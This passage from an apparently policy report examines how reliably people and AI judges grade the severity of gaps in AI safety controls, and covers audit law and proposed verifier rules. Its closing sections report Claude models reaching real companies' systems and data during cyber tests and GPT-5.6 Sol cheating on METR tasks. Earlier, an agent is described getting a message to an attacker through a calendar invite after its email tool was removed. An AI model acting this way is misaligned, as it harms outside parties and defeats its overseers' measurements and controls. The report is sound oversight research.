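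Gwet's AC2 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two grades, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of gaps that the graders called serious. For these gaps that is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, so AC2 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.91.

The same 100 gaps produce 0.16 on three measures and 0.91 on the fourth because the graders called far more gaps minor than serious. If each grader had called half the gaps serious and they had still agreed on 92, all four measures would be about 0.84. Kappa is calculated on the assumption that chance could easily produce so many minor grades, while Gwet's formula is based on the idea that such a lopsided split is a sign the graders were mostly not guessing.

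The two graders called nine different gaps serious between them but agreed on only one, so the 0.91 would badly mislead a board that wants to know which gaps are serious. People who prefer AC2 can fairly object that a lopsided sample, which the graders didn't choose, lowers kappa. Researchers with lopsided grades should report both kinds of measure, and preferably the full table as well.

### Scoring software flaws

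The largest body of evidence about severity grades concerns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to rate software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a user chooses a value for each of eight attributes, such as how much access an attacker needs, and a formula turns these choices into a score. Each score falls into a band from None to Critical.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each score four of eight flaws. They concentrated on three attributes that experienced users had described as troublesome, so they probably found less agreement than they would have across all eight attributes.

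One of the three was Scope, which records whether an attack can damage anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws used to test Scope, about 60% of users chose one answer and 40% the other. Two users picked at random would therefore agree about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they had answered at random.

Users also disagreed about whether an attack required a victim to do something. In one flaw, an attacker plants malicious code on a web page, and the code runs when anybody visits. The official examples treat visiting the page as an action by the victim, but only 58% of users did. When the victim had to click a link from the attacker, 76% gave the official answer.

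Two of the eight items were missing protections, which makes them the most like gaps in controls. One lacked a web setting that makes a certain attack harder, and the other was a server that revealed its software version. Neither lets an attacker in without some other flaw. Severity ratings varied more for the missing setting than for any other item, and some participants said it wasn't a vulnerability at all. Another participant decided the score should be low and arbitrarily chose "physical" access to get one, and a formula can't make grades consistent if graders choose inputs this way.

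Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two they had not seen before. Sixty-eight percent of them changed the severity band of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) were in a different band, 27 higher and 24 lower. The near balance suggests noise rather than a general shift toward higher or lower ratings. Wunder and colleagues deliberately included flaws that users had scored inconsistently the first time, so 43% may be high for CVSS as a whole. Still, people who often disagree with their own earlier grades can't be expected to agree closely with each other.

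Wunder and colleagues also compared answers with the official guidance to test whether they were correct. Users who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Users with more years of CVSS experience were no more accurate, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues, with 73 participants, had found that experience improved accuracy. In another earlier study, by Holm and Afridi, 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. Both earlier studies used older versions of CVSS.

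### Eight raters and a payment system

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) got much better agreement with a related method in *Beyond the Mandate*. They listed 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make purchases for people, and rated them with the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS adds ten factors about AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use, to the 11 basic attributes of a newer CVSS version. Each threat's score is the average of its CVSS score and its total for the ten factors, multiplied by 0.97 because nobody had yet seen the attacks in real use.

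One rater produced the original grades. Eight others, from universities and industry, then practised on two examples and rated a sample of 25 threats. All eight rated the same five threats, and each rated ten more, for a total of 120 ratings. They chose values for the 21 attributes, and the researchers calculated the band from their answers without showing it to them.

The calculated band matched the original one in 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%). With quadratic weights, AC2 was 0.984 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802. The 95% confidence interval for alpha ran from 0.520 to 0.978, so the true agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. Aviv and colleagues used AC2 partly because it is less sensitive to an uneven spread of grades, and they advise reading it alongside the other measures.

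The formula may have hidden some disagreement. Each AI factor is scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and changing one factor by half a point changes the final score by only about 0.24. The Medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters can differ on several factors and still land in the same band.

This protection disappears when a score is near the boundary between two severity ratings. In one threat, misleading text reaches a shopping agent before the user approves a purchase. Its CVSS score is 8.3 and its AI factors total 6.5, which gives an overall score of 7.2, or High. A rater who scored one factor half a point lower would get 6.9, or Medium.

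One person assigned the reference grades using the same rubric, so the 111 matches show that other people can reproduce that person's bands, but not that the bands reflect how much damage each attack would do.

### Three psychiatrists

When experts choose a severity rating directly, agreement can be far worse. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers by AI models to invented messages about mental health problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction. They rated each answer on eight five-point scales, including the likelihood and the severity of potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples.

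| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |

Under the researchers' guidelines, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, and data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions. Graders disagreed significantly more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention deficit disorder.

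Some of these low numbers may reflect bunched ratings, as in the example of the 100 gaps. One psychiatrist's average was above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales, which leaves little variation to correlate. Depending on the AI model, harm ratings were on average only 0.36 to 0.55 of a point from the three psychiatrists' mean. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high harm score is good or bad. This doesn't affect the coefficients if all three psychiatrists read the scale the same way, but readers can't easily tell which psychiatrists thought the answers more dangerous.

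One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, a scale for how clearly an answer acknowledged the AI's limits. Another psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Bunching therefore can't explain the results on this scale.

In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said that to score high, an answer had to explicitly remind the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied their standards consistently, so averaging a 4 from one and a 2 from the other gives a 3 that reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

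### Three AI judges

Developers may want AI models to do the grading, since models can read far more material than people. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three models as graders in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, using a scale for harm done by AI agents. The agents worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and files, which contained hidden instructions to do something harmful. The scale runs from L0, no harmful effect, to L6, a chain of completed harmful actions that escalates. L3 is irreversible damage to the user alone, L4 reaches another person or shared data, and L5 gives somebody new access or powers.

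A program graded 410 runs from records of what the agents did. Three AI judges then graded 188 of those runs from plain descriptions. GPT-5.5 matched the program's grade in 90% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 86% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 97%. Alpha among the judges was 0.91. But all three gave L4 to every run that the program had graded L6.

Only three runs were L6, so this failure barely affected the totals. According to the published counts, 94 of the 188 runs were L0 and 79 were L4. A judge that could only tell those two levels apart would match the program 92% of the time, more often than two of the actual judges did. The alpha of 0.91 is therefore good evidence that the judges could recognise an attack that reached an outsider, but almost no evidence of how they handle the worst cases.

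Adding judges or taking a majority vote wouldn't have corrected an error that all three made. Kohli's nine models also shared mistakes. It is debatable, though, whether the judges were wrong. Owiredu-Ashley's example of L6 is an agent that sends information outside and then deletes the sent message. The scale lists sending to an outsider as L4 and deleting an email as L3, so an L4 is defensible on a literal reading of "escalating".

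### Why the results differ so much

Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the severity of an action can be graded more objectively than how far a model's text complies with a harmful request. An earlier study found much lower agreement on compliance. The comparison with the psychiatrists fits this, since a judge can check in a log whether an agent shared a file, but a psychiatrist has to imagine how an unseen person will react to a paragraph of advice. However, the CVSS attributes are also narrow and technical, and users still split 60 to 40 on Scope. Graders agree on a narrow question only if its definition settles the cases they commonly meet and they have read that definition.

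Agreement also depends on whether the grade is calculated or chosen directly. The raters of the payment system could differ without changing the band, while each psychiatrist's choice was itself the result. But a formula doesn't always keep differences between raters from changing the grade. A CVSS user pointed out that the version disclosure would score zero if it didn't count as a loss of confidentiality.

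The third difference is whether graders disagree at random or because they hold different standards. Random errors tend to cancel, so averaging helps. If the psychiatrists' disagreements about severity had been random, the average of about 14 such raters would have reached an intraclass correlation of 0.75, which the researchers' guidelines class as excellent. If raters hold different standards, a larger panel only gives a more stable average of those standards, and the result still depends on who is on the panel. Having graders rate the same items twice helps to distinguish the two, because random errors scatter a grader's second ratings above and below the first, while a grader who repeats an unpopular rating probably holds a different standard.

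The coefficients also depend on which cases are graded. Half of the AI judges' runs were harmless by design and so easy to tell apart from the others, while the psychiatrists rated answers that may have differed much less in how dangerous they were. The figures 0.91 and −0.001 therefore don't show that AI judges are better graders than psychiatrists.

Graders assessing a gap in an AI developer's controls should be able to agree fairly well on how often a classifier missed staged attacks. They are likely to disagree more about whether slow damage to a country's courts counts as material harm, partly because their values differ.

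### The nearest test of AI controls

These studies all concern software flaws, threats, written answers or agents' actions. There appears to be no published study of how well graders agree on the severity of gaps in AI release or monitoring controls. The closest is probably a small exercise in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026).

Two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM, from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). They could use only specified files from fixed versions of the projects. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60%). Chance alone would have produced 32% agreement, so kappa was 0.41. It rose to 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, because 11 of the 12 disagreements were by a single level.

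Four of the 30 scores concerned monitoring. The assessors agreed on performance monitoring in both vLLM and KServe, and on abuse detection in vLLM. They disagreed on abuse detection in KServe, which one scored 0 and the other scored 1. Four scores are far too few to show whether monitoring is easier to grade than other controls.

Assessors disagreed by two levels only once, on scanning KServe for vulnerabilities. Huang and colleagues found that disagreements were concentrated where documents described a practice but the project's files contained no separate evidence of it. For scanning, assessors were therefore unsure whether the project enforced what it described. Auditors of frontier developers will face the same difficulty when a written procedure looks sound but they can't see whether staff follow it.

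The assessors also had an easier task than grading severity, because they rated how strong each control was without estimating what harm a weak one would let through. Adding that estimate would probably lower agreement.

Volunteers agreed more on another related task in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which scored evaluation reports on seven categories of social impact. Two people independently scored each of 390 items and gave the same score 85.4% of the time. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published at a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. Scoring what a report contains is closer to careful reading than to predicting harm, so the result is encouraging for checking documents but is weaker evidence about grading severity.

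### What helps graders agree

Few of the usual remedies have good before-and-after evidence. The best evidence is for anchors, which are fixed reference points that define each rating. For example, numerical ranges helped readers of climate reports interpret likelihood words. The CVSS users who consulted the official documents were also more accurate, though careful people may be more likely to look things up. The psychiatrists had anchor points too and still disagreed. Jafari and colleagues accept that longer training might have made the ratings look more consistent, but they attribute the remaining disagreement to different professional standards.

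Anchors for AI gaps could be short worked cases. For example, a scheme might count a monitor as having failed for two days in seven if nobody reads its alerts at weekends, even if the software worked throughout. This would settle disagreements about wording, but not about how much risk strangers should bear.

The payment study split a judgement into smaller ones. Its high agreement is encouraging, but no comparison group chose the bands directly, so nobody knows how much the splitting contributed. CVSS also splits its judgement, with mixed results. Sometimes graders don't make the separate judgements they record. The psychiatrists' ratings for the likelihood and severity of harm had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that they formed one overall impression of danger and entered it twice. If so, multiplying the two ratings would square that impression.

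A grader of AI controls should record demand, failure rate, later controls and resulting harm separately. Two graders who differ only on the failure rate can then run another test, whereas they wouldn't know what to test if they had recorded only "High" and "Medium".

Structured discussion is the other common remedy. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two engineers labelled the causes of about a fifth of 156 service incidents, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. When the team later relabelled 31 incidents with the new rules, kappa was 0.89. The paper reports no kappa for the draft rules, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) also held many training sessions with large group discussions, because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

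*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading companies' safety frameworks by the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used for their expert panel. Graders would rate the frameworks, meet in a workshop for discussion, and then revise their ratings. The paper notes that this takes a lot of time and coordination, and it doesn't measure whether the method improves agreement.

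When graders discuss their grades in a meeting, they may end up agreeing because somebody made a good argument or because nobody wanted to contradict the most senior person. The final grades will nearly always look more consistent than the independent grades from before the meeting, so a developer that uses discussion should keep the independent grades and publish agreement on those.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

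The easiest way to raise agreement is to ask graders a simpler question. The psychiatrists would almost certainly have agreed about boundaries if they had only had to check whether an answer contained the words "I am an AI", but they would no longer have been rating whether the answer handled its limits well.

In Owiredu-Ashley's experiments, one defence removed an agent's email tool, and the usual yes-or-no measure of attack success fell from 40% to zero. In one run, however, the agent still reached the attacker by inviting them to a calendar event with the message in its title. The yes-or-no check looked for an email, so graders using it would all have agreed that the defence had stopped every attack.

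A less obvious omission in the payment study is that none of the 21 attributes records how much money an attack could take or how many customers it could affect. Two raters can agree completely on a threat's band without considering whether it would cost one shopper $30 or a million shoppers their savings. Scores for written policies also leave out harm, even when raters can easily agree on the scores. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies 0% for involving internal audit in their safety frameworks.

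Graders can also agree because a scale gives everything the same grade. Huang and colleagues tried a strict rule that scored a project's resistance to each kind of attack by its weakest relevant control. All five projects in their study then got the worst possible result for all 54 kinds, and strengthening eight controls made no difference. Assessors could have disagreed about many individual controls and still reported identical results. A matrix that rates almost every gap at a frontier developer as catastrophic would have the same effect.

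Before measuring agreement, the designers of a grading scheme can check for this by writing pairs of cases that differ only in the harm at stake, such as a monitor that misses rude messages and one that misses requests for help with a weapon. If graders using the scheme give both cases the same grade, their agreement is no reason to trust the scheme.

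## Who assigns the grade and what follows from it

People who grade a developer's controls will often have something to gain from choosing one grade over another, unlike the psychiatrists, engineers and volunteers in the studies of agreement. Suppose a company's policy is to delay a launch for a material weakness but only report a significant deficiency to the board. A safety manager who finds that nobody reads alerts at weekends then has a reason to prefer grading the gap as a significant deficiency, and so does every colleague whose bonus depends on the launch date.

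A grader can bias a grade without writing anything obviously false. The likelihood of a gap is the product of four estimates, each of which has a range. A grader who halves the best estimate of every factor gets a sixteenth of the best overall estimate, which lowers the likelihood by at least one category on a scale where each category covers a factor of ten. A grader who doubles every factor gets 16 times the best overall estimate, so the two results differ by a factor of 256, although both graders may be able to defend each number they used.

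Averaging several graders' estimates, which reduces random disagreement, doesn't help when all the graders want the same launch to go ahead.

### Under-grading in financial audit

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers and an outside auditor assess the same controls at many US public companies, so their grades can be compared. Bedard and Graham (2011) found that companies rated their own deficiencies as less severe than their auditors did. One explanation is that managers understate severity because they dislike announcing a material weakness. But auditors can get into trouble for missing a weakness, which gives them a reason to grade high, and managers may know of compensating controls that an auditor has overlooked. The grades differ in the direction we would expect from these incentives, but we can't tell from the difference alone which grades were right.

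Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008) found that management's own grade swayed the grades auditors gave. An auditor of AI controls should therefore record a grade and the reasons for it before seeing the developer's. This takes almost no extra work, and it leaves a record of any later change.

Researchers can also start with companies that had to restate, or correct, their published accounts and check whether they had reported control weaknesses beforehand. Rice and Weber (2012) found that few had. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025), testimony to a US House subcommittee, cites more recent figures from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group. Between 2013 and 2022, only 8% to 26% of the control reports that preceded a material restatement had identified the relevant accounting issue. In 50% to 60% of cases, companies identified it only after the fact.

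Some of the companies in these figures may have found the fault but graded it too low to publish, since companies have to announce material weaknesses but not significant deficiencies. Others may never have found it. The figures cover only companies whose accounts were wrong, so they leave out false alarms, where a company reported a weakness but its accounts were accurate.

Some of the companies may have published a material error despite having sound controls. Cunningham stresses that effective controls are neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate accounts. A restatement therefore doesn't prove that somebody graded a weakness too low. A harmful incident at an AI developer wouldn't prove that either, but it would be a good reason to re-examine the earlier grades.

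Cunningham argues that companies have come to design controls that are easy to audit rather than effective, and he supports exempting more low-revenue companies from the outside audit of controls. But his testimony also includes evidence in favor of that audit. One study found that companies just above the threshold at which the audit becomes compulsory had lower discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends most on managers' own estimates, than companies just below it.

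His figures also show that many companies admit to serious faults in their controls even when no outside auditor grades them. In 2014, 42.4% of companies exempt from the outside audit concluded that their own controls were ineffective, compared with 23.9% of all companies. Exempt companies tend to be small and probably have weaker controls, so they may still have graded themselves too leniently.

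Companies that report a material weakness don't always fix it. Cunningham cites an early study of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006. Only 59% corrected the problems in the first year after reporting them, and 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later. Any rule for AI therefore has to specify both who assigns the grade and what a developer must do after a bad one.

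### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, it is voluntary and commits the companies to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment.
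2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord has no reporting requirements for auditors, so they don't have to grade what they find. It also doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem. An auditor could write "material weakness" or "room for improvement" about the same broken monitor, and the committee would decide the consequences in either case.

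Weak consequences have the one advantage of giving an internal team less reason to distort a grade. The pressure on the outside auditor is harder to dismiss. The Accord sets no standard for an auditor's qualifications or independence and doesn't involve the government in choosing one, so a company can hire an auditor it expects to be lenient. The company also doesn't have to publish the report, so it could announce a favourable result and keep an unfavourable one private.

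The second and third layers could still produce useful evidence. If the internal team and the outside auditor graded the same gaps separately, the committee could compare their grades, much as Bedard and Graham compared companies' grades with auditors'. If the team consistently graded gaps as less severe than the auditor did, it would have to explain why. The comparison would only work if both used the same scale. The signatories could adopt one, since they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

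### Audits of compliance

State laws on frontier AI have mostly required developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check the companies' claims. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

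Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois, through SB 315, is the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its safeguards for frontier AI. The audits begin in 2028.

A compliance audit serves a different purpose from a severity grade. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require two kinds of review. The first is an annual compliance audit for every large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. An outside auditor would determine whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, describe any "material deviations" and assess its internal controls. The developer could pay the auditor,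 but the payment could not depend on the result.

The developer has less need to influence this auditor because it can influence the standard. Suppose one company promises that staff will read every alert within four hours, and another promises to review alerts "promptly". If neither has anyone on duty at weekends, the auditor will find a clear deviation at the first company and may find none at the second, even though customers and the public face the same danger from both. The bill limits this tactic by having the government set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but how well that works would depend on how specific they were.

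### What a verifier would have to report

The bill's second review is closer to severity grading. It would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety practices were adequate, even if the developer had followed all of them. The review would cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases.

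The bill would require verifiers to report "any identified failure, deficiency, or material weakness" in achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. It defines 22 terms, but none of these three. "Deficiency" and "material weakness" are grades used in financial audit, but "failure" is not, and the middle audit grade, "significant deficiency", is missing. A reader can't tell whether the three terms form a scale of severity or are three names for a problem.

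The words "in achieving acceptable levels" are also ambiguous. The bill accepts mitigation that keeps a model's expected benefits above its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could decide that a broken monitor on a very useful model is not a deficiency and leave it out of the report. A verifier who read the phrase broadly would report every gap that made the mitigation worse. The Under Secretary could settle which reading applies in the rules on the minimum content of assessments, which the bill requires within 180 days of enactment.

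After each report, the developer and the verifier would have to meet these deadlines:

| Step | After a regular report | After a supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier sends the report to the government and the developer together | At least every six months | Within 7 days of determining that an earlier finding, remedy or developer's statement no longer holds |
| Developer sends the verifier its plan for corrective action | 14 days after receiving the report | 7 days after receiving the report |
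| Verifier gives its opinion on the plan | 7 days after receiving the plan | 7 days after receiving the plan |
| Developer sends its response and that opinion to the government | 30 days after receiving the report | 21 days after receiving the report |

These deadlines are the same whether the verifier wrote "deficiency" or "material weakness". A developer would have 14 days to plan the repair of either a missing log or a monitor that misses requests for help with a weapon.

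The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that miss these steps or materially misrepresent facts in their reports. It has no specific fine for a developer that files an honest plan and then carries it out slowly, although the Under Secretary could make rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The regulator could also order a new assessment to check whether the developer had made the repairs.

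The public would learn less than the regulator. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and it could remove details where reasonably necessary to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". A gap is a fault in one of these mechanisms, so a developer could try to justify redacting almost any finding. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, and officials who thought one too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

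### The grade that could stop a model

The bill's most serious consequence depends on a different judgment, which is whether a model's inadequate mitigation poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". If a verifier determines that it does, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and could also do so without a referral.

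The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, "present" could cover any catastrophic risk that exists today, even if the harm is unlikely for years. Every finding of inadequate mitigation might then require a referral. A verifier could also argue that "imminent" must mean something narrower, such as an attack that could plausibly occur within days. A verifier that feared losing its client would have a reason to choose the narrower reading.

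The 72 hours begin when the verifier makes its determination, not when it finds the evidence. A verifier could learn that a model's weapons safeguards have failed, spend three weeks discussing whether the danger is imminent, and arguably still not miss the deadline, because it hasn't yet made a determination. A regulation could fix this by starting the clock when the verifier has reasonable grounds to suspect an imminent risk. The bill already has a similar test for developers, who must report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred.

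### Where the bill stands

LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote was possible.

The bill's other lead author, Representative Lori Trahan, then began to rewrite it. Her outline of 19 November would preserve stricter state laws, expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

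Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had not yet released the full text of the revised bill. The July version was still the latest complete one, so it is unclear whether the revision will define a material weakness. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would probably have to reintroduce this one. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that no federal proposal for mandatory audits has become law.

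### Would verifiers report too much?

The July bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable risk mitigation. To keep its licence, the verifier would have to prove that it had identified the relevant failure, deficiency or material weakness in a report and recommended an adequate remedy. It would also have to prove that the model failed because the developer did not carry out that remedy, and not because of any fault in the verifier's own work.

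This rule seems to favour over-reporting, because a verifier risks its licence over a gap that it leaves out. Let p be the chance that a gap will later show the mitigation to have been inadequate, a the chance that having flagged it would save the licence, L the value of the licence and C the cost to the verifier of flagging it. A verifier that cares only about money will flag the gap if:

> p × a × L > C

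Suppose the licence is worth $100 million, flagging a gap that matters would save the licence half the time, and writing up a minor gap costs $100,000 in staff time and annoyance to the client. The verifier should then flag any gap with more than a 0.2% chance of mattering. But if a grave finding would also raise the chance of losing a $40 million contract by ten percentage points, it costs the verifier an extra $4 million on average, and the verifier should report it only if the gap has more than an 8% chance of mattering. The same licence rule can therefore encourage too many minor findings and too few grave ones.

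The undefined terms make this worse, because a verifier would satisfy the first condition whether it called the gap a failure, a deficiency or a material weakness. Its safest course might be to list every gap and call each one a "deficiency", which would protect the licence without alarming the client. The report would be complete, but a regulator who received 150 gaps with the same label couldn't tell which ones mattered.

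The requirement for an adequate remedy should discourage verifiers from padding their lists of recommendations. A verifier can't protect itself with a vague warning that monitoring "could be improved", and a longer list means more work because it has to assess the developer's response within seven days of receiving it. But a verifier can lose its licence if the developer carries out the recommended remedy and the mitigation still proves inadequate, so it might recommend something so demanding that the developer is unlikely to complete it, and later blame the developer for any failure.

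Some over-reporting is acceptable for the sake of safety, but it does more harm when needless warnings hide the important ones. A better rule would define the grades and protect a verifier only if its grade was reasonable given what it knew at the time. A verifier that had listed a broken weapons monitor among 150 ordinary deficiencies would lose its protection. The regulator would need to judge the grade by the evidence available when the verifier assigned it, because almost any gap looks serious after it has led to a disaster.

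### The dispute over private verifiers

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verification model, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislators can rewrite a law. It favours one public standard and several licensed verifiers that compete and improve their methods. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Private organisations might also recruit specialists faster than a government agency could.

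Critics can point to credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies competed partly for the approval of the companies whose products they graded. They gave their highest grade to many securities that later lost much of their value.

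Very large AI developers would also choose their verifiers. The pressure on verifiers could be greater than it was on the rating agencies, which had many clients. If five developers qualified and five verifiers split the work equally, each verifier would depend on one client for all its income from these assessments. The bill's section on verification has no rule about when a developer may replace its verifier, and it doesn't repeat the ban on payments that depend on the result. It leaves conflicts of interest largely to regulations not yet written.

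Supporters reply that the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide a finished report and look for a more favourable one. They also say that the Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings, and that Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Finally, they argue that a verifier that did poor work could lose its licence, a more direct penalty than damage to its reputation.

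Simultaneous reporting is probably the best of these protections, although a developer could still press for changes to a draft or choose a more lenient verifier the next time. Revocation may be hard to use, because if only two or three organisations can do the work, revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody to assess it. The government would also have few failures to judge verifiers by. Investors can compare credit ratings with thousands of defaults, whereas a verifier could do poor work for years without a catastrophe revealing it. The bill doesn't require the regulator to wait for a catastrophe before revoking a licence, but the regulator would then have to find the inadequate mitigation some other way, so the repeat assessments are important.

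The bill protects verifiers from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove with clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $2 billion in an attack could not sue the verifier. Without this protection, one catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier, and few organisations would accept that risk. But with so little threat of lawsuits, keeping verifiers honest depends mostly on the licence.

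The comparison with rating agencies argues strongly against letting developers choose and pay their verifiers directly, but less strongly against private verification itself. The Under Secretary could assign verifiers to developers, collect the fees and pay the verifiers from a common fund. Verifiers could still compete on the quality of their methods, without having to please the companies they grade. The government could also have a second verifier regrade a random sample of gaps without seeing the first verifier's grades. It could then publish how often the two differed and in which direction.

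These protections would matter more if Congress adopted Trahan's revisions. Fathom also wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Such powers would address weaknesses that companies report but don't repair. They would also make an adverse finding more consequential for the developer, giving it more reason to want a lenient verifier.

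## Three gaps from 2026, graded

Between June and September 2026, gaps became known in evaluation, release and monitoring controls. Anthropic's test environments were open to the internet, OpenAI released a model whose ability an outside tester could not reliably measure, and OpenAI's monitoring missed an agent that entered a government website. The disclosures contain enough detail to grade each gap by the audit definitions, the military matrix and added risk.

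### Test environments that reached real companies

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began looking for anything similar in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents at three organisations, the earliest in April.

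In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the environment had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, that neither company knew about.

In the worst incident, which involved four runs, the model Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems, and the model obtained a security company's credentials. In the third, an internal research model compromised a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

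Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and sent notifications on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

This is a gap in containment, and three missing checks made it worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the companies could have tested every internet path beforehand, watched the logs live or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect public versions, because the tests were meant to measure what the underlying model could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

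### A measurement with three answers

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

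METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

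METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. On 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed the model as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement.

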